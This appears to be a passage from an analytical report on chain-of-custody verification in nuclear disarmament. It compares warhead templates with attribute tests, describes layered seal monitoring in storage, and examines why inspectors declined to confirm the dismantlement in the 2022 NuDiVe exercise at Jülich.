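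The partners expected hosts to restrict inspectors in the dismantling room more than Torland had. In 2009 the inspectors put seals on the inside of the rooms, but under the arrangement discussed in 2017 they could not touch the walls of the dismantling area, and any cameras would watch only the outside. Inspectors would depend even more on checking what passes through the door, unless the parties built an inner room whose walls contained nothing secret.

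The partners also assumed that one dismantlement would take 14 working days, so a single production line would dismantle about 20 warheads a year and need 25 years for 500. When asked why a state could not set aside a building for monitored dismantling, a participant from a nuclear-armed state cited cost and the differences between countries. But a plant with hundreds of warheads to dismantle would probably do little else, and the state could then remove the covered machinery it uses to service other weapons.

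Dunn reports that the participants accepted some uncertainty as unavoidable. None of them would estimate how much confidence inspectors could reach by the end, or how much governments would need.

### The tools at Jülich

France and Germany chose step 8 for their NuDiVe exercises in 2019 and 2022. Quinet explained that the exercises tested whether inspectors could establish that nobody had diverted fissile material during dismantling, and were not meant to simulate the physical work. In the scenario, the host had already removed the high explosive.

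The stand-in for the warhead's plutonium was better than the one used in 2009. It combined californium-252, which emits neutrons, with barium-133, which emits gamma rays, to imitate roughly 50 grams of plutonium. This was the smallest amount that the portal monitor, a pair of detector columns at the exit, could reliably detect without significant shielding. A whole warhead component would contain far more, so there was a fair margin for detection. Heavy shielding could reduce that margin, so the 2017 participants had also suggested weighing the containers on the way out.

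For the gamma sweep, the 2022 teams used a camera that images where gamma rays come from. In 2019, a member of the host team had moved a hand-held detector over the walls and floor while an inspector gave directions. According to the *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the camera made the sweep considerably easier, covered places that are awkward to reach, and left less room for human error. The inspectors could ask the host to put a sealed test source in view. If the source appeared in the image, they had some reason to believe that a hidden one would too. The teams still did the neutron sweep by hand.

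Five surveillance cameras covered the rooms and each other, so anybody who interfered with one camera should have been visible on another. The pictures went to the inspectors' terminal, and the host then reviewed them. The system was meant to let the inspectors reconstruct events they had not seen in person.

On the main day, the teams swept the dismantling room, brought in the warhead's container and used TRIS, the American measuring system, to check it against a radiation template. After the simulated dismantling, the host had two containers sealed, the empty warhead container and one holding other components. Both passed the portal monitor without an alarm. In a real inspection they would also have had a separate radiation measurement, which the teams did not simulate. The teams then sealed the container holding the fissile component and recorded a new template of it. Because of problems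 during this sealing, the inspectors did not confirm the dismantlement.

### Templates and attribute tests

An attribute test compares an object with agreed limits, and a template compares it with an earlier measurement. In 2022 the organisers used the template to show that an item was the one the teams had measured before, although the designers of TRIS originally meant it to confirm that an item was a warhead.

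Suppose a container holds two kilograms of plutonium on Monday, and somebody removes all but 600 grams by Thursday. An attribute test with a 500-gram threshold would pass the container both times. The container should no longer match a template recorded on Monday, because the radiation would be weaker and probably distributed differently. But if it held a convincing dummy on both days, it would match the template, whereas an attribute test might detect that the plutonium was missing.

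| | Attribute test | Radiation template |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the item with | Agreed limits | An earlier measurement |
| A green light means | The item is within the limits | The item matches the earlier one |
| Host has to reveal | The limits, and so something about the design | Very little |
| Passes a fake if | The fake is within the limits | The earlier item was also a fake |
| Helps with the initialisation problem | Partly | Only if the reference item is known to be real |

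A template also cannot easily tell one warhead from another of the same type, so the container still needs a tag.

Two measurements of the same item usually differ, because radiation arrives at random. If the machine records about 10,000 gamma rays in an energy band each time, the difference between the two counts will have a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141, which is 1.4% of the count. If the machine compares ten bands and requires them all to agree within two standard deviations, an honest host will fail about 37% of the time. Allowing three standard deviations reduces this to about 3%, but a substitute whose radiation differed by 2% in every band would then pass more than half the time, compared with about 4% under the stricter rule. Longer measurements reduce both kinds of error, because with 100 times as many counts, the same number of standard deviations is a ten times smaller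 percentage of the count.

Participants in the 2017 discussion also pointed to the practical limits of having to put the detector in exactly the same place each time and keep the surroundings the same. The participants still saw a good deal of promise in templates, which could expose a decoy, help the inspectors recover after a lapse in custody, and build confidence as successive warheads matched.

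A template that still worked after dismantling would be particularly valuable, since inspectors could use it to match the component coming out with the warhead that went in. An ordinary template is unlikely to do this, because taking the warhead apart changes the shape and surroundings of the material, and so its radiation. At Jülich, the teams recorded a new template after dismantling and relied on the sweeps, seals and portal monitor to link it to the earlier one.

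One technical adviser suggested basing the template on isotopic composition, which dismantling does not alter. An information barrier could then compare the plutonium before and after dismantling without revealing the measurements. But if the host had made the plutonium for many warheads in one batch, its composition would be much the same in all of them, and a match would show only that the component came from the right batch.

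## Keeping custody in storage and in transport

Dismantling a warhead takes weeks, but the warhead may be stored for years beforehand and its plutonium for decades afterward. Inspectors cannot stay that long. If they come for one week a year, they are away 98% of the time and have to judge what happened in their absence from the seals, cameras and sensors they left on the host's territory.

Keeping custody in storage is in one respect easier than following a dismantlement, because very little is supposed to happen in a storage facility and any opening stands out. But a facility may hold thousands of containers, and some of the devices monitoring them will eventually fail. If inspectors relied on a single seal on the only door and it failed, they would have to measure every container again, through an information barrier, before they could say anything about the contents.

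### Layers and segments

The Trilateral Initiative had to deal with this because it planned to measure the weapons plutonium as it entered the store and to rely mainly on monitoring after that. American, Russian and IAEA experts began working on the monitoring in February 2000 and had provisionally agreed a set of requirements by April 2001. *General Technical Requirements (GTR) for Inventory Monitoring Systems (IMS)* (Pshakin, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2001) summarises the requirements, and *Trilateral Initiative Inventory Monitoring Systems* (Mangan, Matter and colleagues) applies them to stores of plutonium in classified shapes.

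The system had to identify each container, record where it was, and show whether anybody had opened it. The experts called their design LASSO, for Layered and Segmented System Organization. Each layer of monitoring covers the whole inventory, but the inner layers are divided into smaller segments, down to individual containers with sensors on them.

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers in ten vaults of 100. Cameras watch the entrance to the building, and each vault door and each container has a seal. If the cameras fail one night, the inspectors can no longer rule out that somebody came in, so they check the seals on the vault doors. If nine are intact, the 900 containers behind those doors need no further checks. If the tenth has failed, the inspectors check the 100 container seals in that vault, and if three of those have failed too, they measure those three containers again.

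Layers that fail independently greatly reduce re-measuring. If every device had a 5% chance of failing between visits, container seals alone would leave about 50 of the 1,000 containers to re-measure each time. With all three layers, the average would be about one container every eight visits. But a power cut could stop the cameras and any electronic seals together. Mangan and colleagues thought independent layers were unlikely to fail for the same reason, although that depends on designers using different kinds of device. Passive seals on the containers, for example, would keep working if the electronic ones on the doors lost power.

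The layers also help when the host has a good reason to open a vault. The experts expected containers to stay in place for several years after loading, though annual safety inspections might require the host to move some of them. Opening a vault to do this breaks its seal, but inspectors can still rely on the seals on the containers that the host did not touch.

The experts' worst-case target was that failures should never leave more containers to re-measure than the IAEA would normally pick at random for re-measurement. This shows that they did not mean to rely on seals alone. The target also limited the burden on the host, since bringing a container from the store to the measuring room could take a long time.

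### Equipment that has to run unattended

The equipment had to work without servicing between inspections. If a sensor lost its connection to the central computer, it had to store its own data for at least the longest expected gap between visits. Each record needed a time and a unique identifier, so that inspectors would notice a missing record. The system also had to log every power failure. It had to synchronise its clocks daily, with a drift of no more than a second a day, so that inspectors could match an opened door with the right camera picture.

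The system would also report the condition of its equipment to the facility's operator. An honest host could then arrange a repair before a small fault caused a long gap in monitoring, but a dishonest host would know when a layer wasn't working. This risk, which the requirements don't address, is another reason to have several layers.

All the data from a store of classified plutonium had to stay at the facility for review, and the inspectors could take away only what the IAEA and the state had agreed on. The host would design and build the system, and the IAEA would approve it. Pshakin and colleagues list 12 documents that the IAEA would need first, including the software code and a plan for acceptance tests. An independent team would also look for vulnerabilities. These rules should make authentication easier than it would be for equipment the host had built privately.

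Monitoring would start during loading, which could take years. The host and inspectors would begin with the individual containers, then close each vault as it filled, and complete the outermost layer last. Containers that arrived early would therefore have some protection from the start, though less than once the store was full. The host and inspectors would follow the reverse order when the plutonium left for conversion.

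### What happened at Mayak and Savannah River

The parties chose the sites gradually. An early joint statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997), named the unfinished Mayak store and "one or more" American facilities. By then, Russian and IAEA experts had visited plutonium sites at Hanford, Rocky Flats and Argonne-West in the United States, and IAEA staff had been to Mayak. The American sites that the IAEA named in 2001 included Savannah River, which had a store called K-Area, and Lynchburg, a plant for diluting uranium. Lynchburg would have needed custody only until the uranium was no longer useful for weapons.

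The experts also looked at civilian practice. In March 2001 a group visited the large plutonium store at Sellafield in Britain, and in April the experts held a workshop at a Japanese plutonium fuel plant to see how its inspection systems could be adapted. Workers at such plants are used to inspectors, and the plutonium is not in a secret shape, so the visits could help more with seals and sensors than with protecting secrets.

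The legal plan was stricter than anything the nuclear-weapon states had accepted before. Their existing voluntary agreements let them choose which facilities the IAEA may inspect. According to Mayhew, the Initiative's Model Verification Agreement would generally have barred a state from withdrawing material it had submitted. Monitoring would have continued indefinitely unless the material moved to another IAEA inspection arrangement or became unusable through consumption or dilution.

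The parties also discussed letting a state substitute other material of equivalent amount and isotopic content. This would have complicated custody, because inspectors would have had to tell an authorised exchange from a diversion. The parties never settled when material became "practically irrecoverable", the point at which the IAEA could stop monitoring it. They also did not agree on an official cost. One unofficial estimate was $10 million a year for the whole arrangement, including equipment and inspectors.

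The storage system seems never to have got beyond general requirements. In July 2001, Pshakin and colleagues still listed preliminary designs for Mayak and K-Area as possible future work, along with a computer model of each site and a study of neutron monitoring. The Initiative closed the following year. Its measuring machine, AVNG, was later built and demonstrated, but the storage system had no comparable trial. Rockwood and Shea, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still be the basis for new ones. That is plausible for the legal text, but the technical requirements would need more work because they date from 2001.

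Russia's plans for Mayak also shrank. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation, reports that the original plan was for two stores with a combined capacity of about 500 tonnes of fissile material. In 2003 Alexander Rumyantsev, the minister who had represented Russia in the trilateral talks of 2001, wrote to the Americans that there would be one store, holding only 25 tonnes of plutonium.

According to SRNL (2020), the national laboratory at Savannah River, IAEA inspectors had been visiting K-Area for almost twenty years under a different arrangement, to check excess plutonium that the United States had placed under its voluntary agreement. This is good evidence that international inspectors can keep plutonium at a nuclear weapons site under custody for a long time. It is weaker evidence for the Initiative's plan, because the United States was not bound to keep the material under inspection,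 and the inspectors presumably did not have to deal with secret shapes.

### LETTERPRESS, October 2017

The Quad's LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington dealt with warheads in storage on their way to dismantlement. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, points out that Britain's earlier exercises had concentrated on dismantling, which might come late in a disarmament process. LETTERPRESS dealt with the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, which could come sooner. It lasted two weeks, and about 50 people from the four countries took part as planners, players and evaluators.

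*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* describes a scenario in which two nuclear-armed states had agreed to large reductions and had invited two neighbours without nuclear weapons to join the inspecting body. The weapon was a gravity bomb called the B5, and the players used cases from the WE177, a retired British bomb. Bombs came from their bases to an interim store at an invented site, Notinghon. Some were waiting to be dismantled, and others would be refurbished and returned to service.

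The treaty's transport rules borrowed from New START. The host had to report a bomb's departure and arrival no later than five days after the journey ended, so it did not have to reveal a convoy's movements beforehand. It also had to announce that it intended to send a batch for dismantlement, so that inspectors could request a visit before the bombs left. Inspectors could not follow a bomb on the road and had to rely on its seals and tag when it arrived.

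The inspectors first established custody of two bunkers, one for the bombs awaiting dismantlement and one for measurements and equipment. They then checked each declared bomb with two systems. The British–Norwegian information barrier tested whether its plutonium's isotopic ratio was below an agreed value. TRIS, the American system later used at Jülich, compared the bomb's radiation with a template recorded from a bomb in active service on the site.

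Taking the template from a bomb in service made it less likely that the template came from a dummy, but the host had to declare that all B5s had very similar radiation signatures. If a real stockpile contained several versions, the host would have to reveal how the bombs were grouped, or the parties would have to accept a looser match to the template.

The inspectors also chose a bunker at random from those declared empty, and the teams measured the neutrons inside. This was a check for undeclared bombs, which a chain of custody on declared bombs cannot detect. The check was less simple than it looked, because the planners had to decide how inspectors should choose a location, how the host should stop movement around the site in the meantime, and what to do if the host could not immediately interrupt its work.

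Finally, the inspectors checked the tags on the bombs selected for dismantlement and had seals fitted to the bombs and their containers for the journey to the dismantlement plant. There they checked the seals and tags and repeated the radiation measurements on every bomb. The exercise ended when they released the bombs for dismantling.

The teams tried two kinds of tag. One was a label of reflective particles, similar to the glitter used in Norway. The other used eddy currents (small electric currents induced in metal) to read a pattern in the object itself, so there was no label to move. The teams also put adhesive seals and an electronic loop seal, the Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM), on the doors of monitored areas. They only pretended to have video cameras.

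The clearest lesson was that handling data can take inspectors a lot of time. They put the memory cards holding seal photographs in a tamper-indicating enclosure, carried it out while both sides watched, and compared the pictures by hand. The players found this slow and difficult. The electronic seals and the templates had cryptographic protection, so the inspectors could confirm on the spot that nobody had changed them. Nearly all the players said custody was important and frustrating.

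This supports using more cryptography, but the exercise left out equipment authentication. In a real inspection, some of the time saved on reviewing pictures would go into checking the electronic seals and their readers, though the parties might be able to do much of that beforehand.

### Templates for a single journey

During planning, the Quad discussed another use for TRIS. The inspectors could have recorded a new template of each bomb before it left Notinghon and compared the bomb with that template on arrival at the dismantlement plant. A match would have been evidence that nobody had swapped the bomb on the road.

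The host would not have needed to declare that all B5s were alike, because each bomb would have been compared only with itself. The template would have been needed only for the journey, so nobody would have had to protect it for the life of the treaty. But this approach would not have solved the initialisation problem.

The planners decided to use TRIS to confirm the bombs instead. That gave them a harder policy question to examine, but the single-journey template may be better for transport. The host would have to disclose very little, and the inspectors could use the template on any type of weapon if both ends of the journey had suitable equipment.

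### What the Quad published

The organisers concluded that the multilateral inspecting body had succeeded, and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. The exercise supports these conclusions for friendly states with a common plan. It provides less evidence about custody lasting years, because a seal that lasts two weeks may fail after a few years.

Plant notes that, unlike the UK–Norway Initiative, the Quad gave only general briefings and published no detailed exercise report. Somebody planning a new store can therefore learn which technologies the Quad tried, but not how often each one failed. The partners had wanted a repeatable exercise, but Plant thought another was unlikely because of the cost. He also pointed out that the Quad first promised to develop a "model verification protocol" but by 2018 promised only "model verification strategies", and he wondered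 whether the British and American governments were more comfortable with the weaker wording.

### JUNEX 22, Brussels

IPNDV studied storage and transport through discussion. According to Hiroshima for Peace, more than 40 experts from 13 countries spent four days online in June 2021 simulating how a warhead would be removed from a road-mobile missile and placed in storage. A year later, the partnership moved on to the next part of the warhead's route.

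NTI (2022) describes JUNEX 22, a tabletop exercise held in Brussels in June 2022, in which teams of hosts and inspectors worked through the transport and long-term storage of a fictional state's warheads. Three animations showed the inspection before transport, the checks on arrival at the storage site, and the confirmation of warheads already in storage.

These are the right stages to rehearse, because custody passes from the seals around a building to the seals on a container and back. However, NTI says only that the exercise gave participants insight into the protocols and helped them identify challenges, which it does not name, so it is hard to tell whether JUNEX 22 changed anybody's view of how to monitor a store. A tabletop exercise also cannot test whether a seal survives a journey by lorry, though it can show that a procedure omits a step or gives two people the same job.

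### How much to seal, visit and measure

The Trilateral documents and LETTERPRESS leave the parties with three main choices.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main weakness | Planned or tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the whole store | Few seals to check | One failure affects everything inside | LETTERPRESS, on bunkers |
| Seal each container | A failure affects one item | Many seals to fit and maintain | Trilateral plan, as the inner layer |
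| Visit often | People can notice the unexpected | Disrupts the site and costs more | Inspections on request in LETTERPRESS |
| Monitor remotely | Quick warning without a visit | The host must let data out | Some civilian IAEA seals |
| Re-measure items | Can catch a swap that the seals missed | Slow, and requires an information barrier | LETTERPRESS, on arrival |
| Rely on seals | Leaves the items where they are | No help if the seal is wrong | Trilateral plan, between inspections |

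Sealing both the store and the containers takes less work than it may seem. Fitting 1,000 container seals takes a long time, but the host would do it gradually as the containers arrived. At five minutes per seal, checking all 1,000 would take 83 hours, while checking the seals on ten vault doors would take under an hour. Inspectors need to check the container seals only when an outer layer has failed, or when they want to test a few at random. For a small bunker that the host will empty within weeks, a good door seal may be enough.

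The choice between visits and remote monitoring depends partly on how quickly the parties need to know about a diversion. If inspectors come once a year and the host removes something the day after they leave, the inspectors may not find out for almost twelve months. Remote monitoring could shorten this to hours, but it would give foreigners a continuous view of activity at a weapons site. The Trilateral experts required inspectors to review the data at the facility. This suits a state with thousands of other warheads, which would gain little from a few months' head start.

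One compromise between the two is to put sensors on the equipment that handles and transports warheads, and compare the readings with the movements the host reports. Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, a study from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The host could release the sensor data at agreed intervals, or provide only a hash of it. The proposal is meant to reduce visits, and the study rates direct checks on whether a container holds a warhead as highly intrusive. Using sensors this way should work well for tracking routine movements, but it relies on the sensors covering all the equipment that could move a warhead.

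Inspectors cannot easily use re-measurement in place of seals in a large store. If a host had swapped 100 of 1,000 containers, measuring 29 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of including at least one swapped container. For the same chance, they would need to measure about 258 if the host had swapped ten, and 950 if it had swapped only one. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal a general failure of the seals and discourages large diversions.

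Re-measurement makes more sense in transport than in storage. Once a container is on a lorry, the vault and the building no longer protect it, so the inspectors have only its own seal and tag to rely on. Batches for dismantlement will also usually be small, so measuring every item on arrival, as the LETTERPRESS teams did, seems a reasonable way to make up for the missing layers.

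## Judging a break in custody

Custody will sometimes break even when the parties plan carefully, and they must then decide what the break means. When the British and Norwegian teams lost sight of their seals in 2010, little depended on it, because the inspectors were there only to get to know the building. In the second NuDiVe exercise, which France and Germany held at the Jülich research centre from 4 to 8 April 2022, a break led the inspectors to report that they could not confirm the dismantlement, although nobody seems to have tried to divert anything. The hosts, the inspectors and the evaluators all published their reasons, which makes the exercise an unusually good example of how different sides judge the same break.

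### Three rooms and a corridor

According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022), 24 experts from the United States, France and nine other countries played the inspectors, hosts and evaluators. The inspection team had six members. On the host team, technicians from Sandia National Laboratories, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and the German radiation protection office operated the specialised equipment.

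The hosts represented Ipindovia, which in this scenario had 1,000 warheads and had to cut them to 500 under a treaty. They were to take one warhead apart in a dismantling room. Next to that room were a measurement room for the TRIS template system and an equipment room for the camera terminal, spare seals and tools, and a corridor joined all three. The inspectors had the dismantling and measurement rooms swept for radioactive material. They did not ask for a sweep of the equipment room, because the procedures never sent the warhead or its parts there.

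The 2022 exercise used the same radioactive source as in 2019 to stand in for the plutonium, and the *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* reports that its intensity had decreased slightly. But the source's californium-252 has a half-life of about 2.6 years, so the neutron signal had probably fallen by nearly half since the first exercise. The portal monitor still raised an alarm when the source passed, which makes the detection result a little more impressive.

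The teams had argued from the start about how many inspectors could be present. The full procedures called for two inspectors to apply and record a seal, but a shorter checklist allowed only one. The inspectors wanted two because they were overheating in their protective suits and so that one could back up the other in a dispute. The hosts refused at first, then offered an extra host to look after the inspector. They finally accepted a "floating" inspector, who could watch over colleagues and give an opinion but not do any verification work.

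### Thursday afternoon

On Thursday 7 April, the fourth day, the hosts finished the simulated dismantling. The procedures required them to seal the container holding the fissile component first, using the EOSS electronic seal, inside the dismantling room and in front of two inspectors. Nobody was allowed to move it until it was sealed.

The teams agreed to deal first with the empty warhead container and the one holding other parts, while an inspector watched the door. When they came to the component, a host suggested sealing it in the equipment room, because the hosts believed only one laptop could operate the seal and that laptop had to stay connected to the cameras there. An inspector agreed without asking the team leader, and the hosts wheeled the unsealed container down the corridor on a cart.

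The inspectors later reviewed the camera footage and describe it in the *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. The container stood at the back of the equipment room, apparently against the wall, in view of only one camera. It was left alone for a while because the inspector was talking with several hosts in the corridor. One host came in, searched through a box of equipment and left without going near the container. When the group returned to apply the seal, the same host leaned over the container while the inspector was busy with the seal.

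A second inspector then arrived, sent the surplus hosts out and had a new colleague replace the first inspector. Shortly afterwards, the only camera with a view of the container froze and went blank. The inspectors reported that it stayed blank for over 20 minutes, while the organisers reported a few minutes. The inspectors' figure is probably more accurate, because they had searched the recordings for such gaps.

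The laptop failed to show that the seal had closed, so the hosts' technicians fetched another laptop, which showed that it had. Neither team had examined the replacement, and nobody declared it authenticated. The hosts then moved the container to the measurement room, where the teams recorded a new template with TRIS. Afterward, the hosts took the container out of the building.

The inspectors raised their concerns that evening and asked for the footage. On Friday, after repeating the sweeps of the dismantling room, they told the hosts they could not confirm the dismantlement. According to the evaluators, the hosts seemed surprised, and the organisers were concerned and disappointed.

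### Three verdicts on the same events

| | Hosts | Inspectors | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the container moved | A misunderstanding about laptops, and both sides agreed | A host gave an instruction that the inspector should have refused | Inexperienced players decided without their leaders |
| Who watched it | One or two inspectors, at all times | Nobody for a while, then one distracted inspector | One inspector among as many as six hosts |
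| Cameras | Covered it most of the time | The only useful camera failed | Failed when the inspectors most needed them |
| Electronic seal | No mention of the failed laptop | Useful new technology | Untrustworthy after two unapproved laptops |
| Conclusion | Nobody could have diverted the material | Diversion remained possible | The inspectors had lost confidence for identifiable reasons |

The hosts relied on the inspectors' line of sight and on the portal monitor in the corridor. Their claim about line of sight is credible for the move itself, but it conflicts with the inspectors' description of the footage from afterwards. The portal monitor doesn't help much, because a container of plutonium sets it off whether or not somebody has removed part of the contents. The hosts also knew what they had done, but they couldn't share that evidence.

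The inspectors could not rule out a hidden opening in the wall behind the container, since nobody had searched that room. They also could not rule out that the host who leaned over the container had taken something out or put something in, or that somebody had attached material to the cart, because it had only ever passed the monitor with a container on it. They even suggested that the two inspectors present during the camera failure might have been distracted, coerced or bribed.

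That last worry seems excessive. If the testimony of two inspectors has no value without a camera, then most of the inspection was worthless, since the cameras covered only the corridor and the equipment room. The period before the second inspector arrived was much more damaging, because the container was unsealed, in an unsearched room, and unattended for part of the time. This alone would justify the inspectors' decision not to confirm the dismantlement, and in declining they did not accuse the hosts of anything.

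The evaluators were more interested in why the mistakes happened, and blamed poor preparation, contradictory documents and players who made decisions without their leaders. They also took the seal more seriously than anyone else did. They argued that the first laptop could have put malicious software into the seal, and that the second could only have repeated what the altered seal reported. The inspectors praised the seal in their report and did not mention the laptops. The organisers treated the replacement as an oversight in running the exercise, but agreed that in a real inspection it would have broken custody irreversibly.

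### Which of the failures the teams could have repaired

Simple rules would have prevented most of these failures, and some of those rules were already in the written procedures. It is harder to say whether the teams could have repaired the damage afterwards.

| Failure | Rule that would have prevented it | Could the teams have repaired it? |
|---|---|---|
| The component left the dismantling room unsealed | No movement before sealing | Yes, while the container, the cart and the people were still inside |
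| An inspector accepted a new plan on the spot | No deviation without both leaders | Yes, if the leaders had heard of it at once |
| One inspector worked among many hosts | Two inspectors at all times, and a limit on hosts | No, because nobody could back up the inspector's account |
| The container entered an unswept room on an unswept cart | Sweep every room and cart that might be needed | Largely, by sweeping the room and cart before either was released |
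| The only camera with a view failed | Overlapping cameras, and somebody watching them live | No, apart from the inspectors' own testimony |
| An unapproved laptop replaced one that had failed | Pre-approved spares in a sealed box | Only for the future, with a new seal and an approved laptop |
| Custody of TRIS lapsed | Seal or watch it whenever it is idle | Only by authenticating it again |

Several of these repairs depended on acting quickly. If the inspectors had understood what had happened and stopped everything while the container was still in the equipment room, they could have reasoned by elimination, as in the dismantling room. Any missing material would have had to be in the room, on the cart, on a person, or gone through an opening. The teams could have swept the room, searched the wall, passed the empty cart through the monitor and scanned everybody with hand-held detectors. If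 they had found nothing, they would have restored most of their confidence within an hour or two. The cameras were recording, but apparently nobody on the inspection team was watching, so the problem was discovered only after the container and cart had left the building.

Later measurements could not replace this, because the teams recorded the component's first template only after the gap. The scenario also provided for an attribute measurement of the separated containers, which could have detected a swap for something harmless but not the removal of a small part of the component.

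Replacing the electronic seal would have had a similar limit. The inspectors could have had it cut off and a new one fitted using an approved laptop, provided they had watched the container throughout. The new seal would have protected the container on its way to storage, but it would not have shown what happened while the container stood unsealed in the equipment room.

### Rules for the next break

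The exercise had a reasonable procedure for disputes. Any inspector could object at any time, and the host would halt the work if possible. The two leaders would try to settle the matter on the spot and, if they failed, in a meeting outside the controlled area, where they could agree on extra measures. If that failed too, the inspectors would describe the problem in an appendix to their report, the host would add a comment, and a committee set up under the treaty would consider it.

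But the procedure depended on somebody objecting, and nobody objected when the container went into the wrong room. Certain events should therefore stop the work automatically. A treaty could list a few, such as an unsealed item leaving its room, an inspector being left alone, a camera failing, or a device turning up that is not on the agreed list. After a stop, nobody could leave or remove anything until both leaders agreed on a remedy.

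The procedures also had fallbacks for some failures but not others. If the inspectors found a broken seal on a storage box, the teams could switch to a backup box, but the procedures gave no instructions for a failed laptop when using the electronic seal on the plutonium container. The organisers acknowledged afterwards that moving and sealing the warhead and component containers were the key steps, because repeating them can hardly correct a mistake. Fallbacks matter most at steps like these, which the teams cannot redo as they can a room sweep.

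This also suggests an answer to a disagreement about flexibility. The 2019 evaluators recommended more of it, and the 2022 organisers provided it. The 2022 evaluators then wanted stricter control, including an organiser with authority to intervene. It seems sensible to let the teams combine tasks and reorder repeatable ones, but not to let them improvise where an unsealed component goes, who watches it or which devices touch it.

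The rule that both leaders must approve a deviation works only if they can be reached. At Jülich, the inspectors' telephone did not work at first, and the hosts gave up on their walkie-talkies and used WhatsApp. The hosts recommended that leaders be easy to reach or physically present. But if the building limits how many people can be inside, a leader who is present takes the place of a working inspector, so a reliable telephone line is probably better.

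A treaty also needs a rule for breaks that nobody can repair. If accidents of this kind affected 2% of Ipindovia's 500 dismantlements, about ten warheads would be left unconfirmed even if the host never cheated. The parties could hardly abandon the treaty over the first one. They might count such a warhead as still existing, or require the host to dismantle another under closer watch. Because a cheating host could try to disguise diversions as accidents, inspectors should also track how often breaks occur. Ten breaks in 500 dismantlements might be bad luck, but 25 would need an explanation.

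### Why 2019 went better

The organisers judged the first NuDiVe exercise, held in the same building in September 2019, to be a success. Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* that states with and without nuclear weapons can carry out multilateral verification together. Judged on cooperation, the 2022 exercise also did well. Its project leader wanted to show that states without nuclear weapons could help to verify disarmament without learning secrets, and the failed confirmation does not count against that. But the exercise did not maintain the chain of custody throughout, which the two governments had said would be its focus.

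The published participation figures for the 2019 exercise look inconsistent. The Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*, a Franco-German statement, gives some 30 experts from 13 countries and names all 13. Niemeyer and colleagues give 11 countries, and NTI gives more than 20 participants from 11 countries. The lower figures probably leave out the organisers, France and Germany, since the list of 13 includes both and Niemeyer and colleagues count the 11 separately from them. The 2022 figure is also 11 countries, but it includes France. On that reading, the second exercise was somewhat smaller than the first, with 24 experts instead of about 30.

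The 2019 and 2022 exercises differed much more in preparation than in size. Before the 2019 exercise, the teams met in person several times on the fringes of other meetings, divided up the roles and identified the key moments. They went through the documents together the day before. The organisers had held a dry run that June, which an American adviser, Alicia Swift, told Kindler went "extremely well". In 2022 the pandemic prevented such meetings and repeatedly changed who was on the teams. Some equipment arrived very late, and there was no time for a dry run. TRIS had nearly shaken apart in shipment, and the Sandia specialists had to reassemble it.

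The participants were less experienced too. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification, and two of the four hosts who answered the evaluators' first questionnaire described themselves as novices. The 2022 organisers had also added four technologies, including the electronic seal whose laptop caused the trouble. The extra equipment gave the inspectors more evidence, which they valued, but it also meant that more could go wrong for poorly prepared teams. So the comparison is weak evidence of whether the 2022 procedures were worse than those of 2019.

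### No host was told to cheat

The hosts in these exercises played honest states. A UK government presentation (2012) on the 2009 exercise describes the Torland hosts' task as demonstrating compliance in a "co-operative process" while protecting sensitive information. The Ipindovian hosts wrote in 2022 that their country wanted to show the world its commitment to the treaty. No published account of the British–Norwegian, American–British, Quad or IPNDV exercises seems to describe a host instructed to divert anything. The American field tests of the 1960s did include evasion.

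The planners had good reasons to begin with honest hosts. There is little point in testing the procedure against a cheat if two teams can't complete it when both want it to succeed. Trials with honest hosts also show how often the procedure fails to clear somebody innocent. In the 2022 exercise, for example, the host who searched through the box and leaned over the container behaved much as a cheat might. The evaluators describe one host who repeatedly acted without telling anybody, and they attribute this to confusion about roles.

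To find out how often inspectors would catch a dishonest host, future organisers could decide by a secret draw whether the host will cheat, and tell only the hosts and the evaluators the result. Everybody else would know that cheating was possible, as in a real inspection. Inspectors could then either miss cheating or wrongly suspect an honest host, and the evaluators could record both kinds of mistake. The exercise would probably be less friendly, and some governments may dislike having their officials play cheats. The organisers would also have to keep the details of any successful diversion private. After more than a decade of exercises with honest hosts, these drawbacks seem manageable.

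A few such trials would not establish a reliable detection rate. If inspectors caught the host in all of five independent attempts, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%, and showing a rate above 95% would take 59 detections in a row, which is impractical at one exercise every few years. Staged cheating is more useful for finding weaknesses the planners overlooked, since a single success by the host would reveal one. Organisers could also rehearse single steps, such as sealing a container in a crowded room, dozens of times in a week.

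Other features of the exercises also limit what they can prove. Real inspectors would be better trained than the Jülich players, so an honest host might do better than Ipindovia did. But the players knew the procedures in advance and had no real secrets to protect or warheads to lose. They ate lunch in the same place, and on the third evening they sealed the corridor door with imaginary seals because other people might need to use it. The organisers sometimes did things that a host would do, which added to the crowd around the inspectors. The evaluators suspected that some players were competing with each other, or stayed in the controlled area when exhausted or ill because they wanted to lead the work.

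### The missing measure of confidence

The field still lacks the metric for confidence that Britain and Norway wanted after their 2009 exercise. The 2009 inspectors were highly confident even though their cameras were imaginary. The 2022 inspectors had real cameras, a radiation template and an electronic seal, but refused to give confirmation. Both judgements may have been right, but nobody can compare them without a common measure.

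The evaluators at Jülich came closest to measuring it. They gave the players questionnaires before and after the inspection, asking whether the inspectors felt they could become confident, how the hosts' behaviour affected them, and what the equipment left uncertain. They also set out to compare the inspectors' perceptions with what the evaluators had observed. These methods are a good way to learn why inspectors feel confident, but they don't show whether that confidence is justified.

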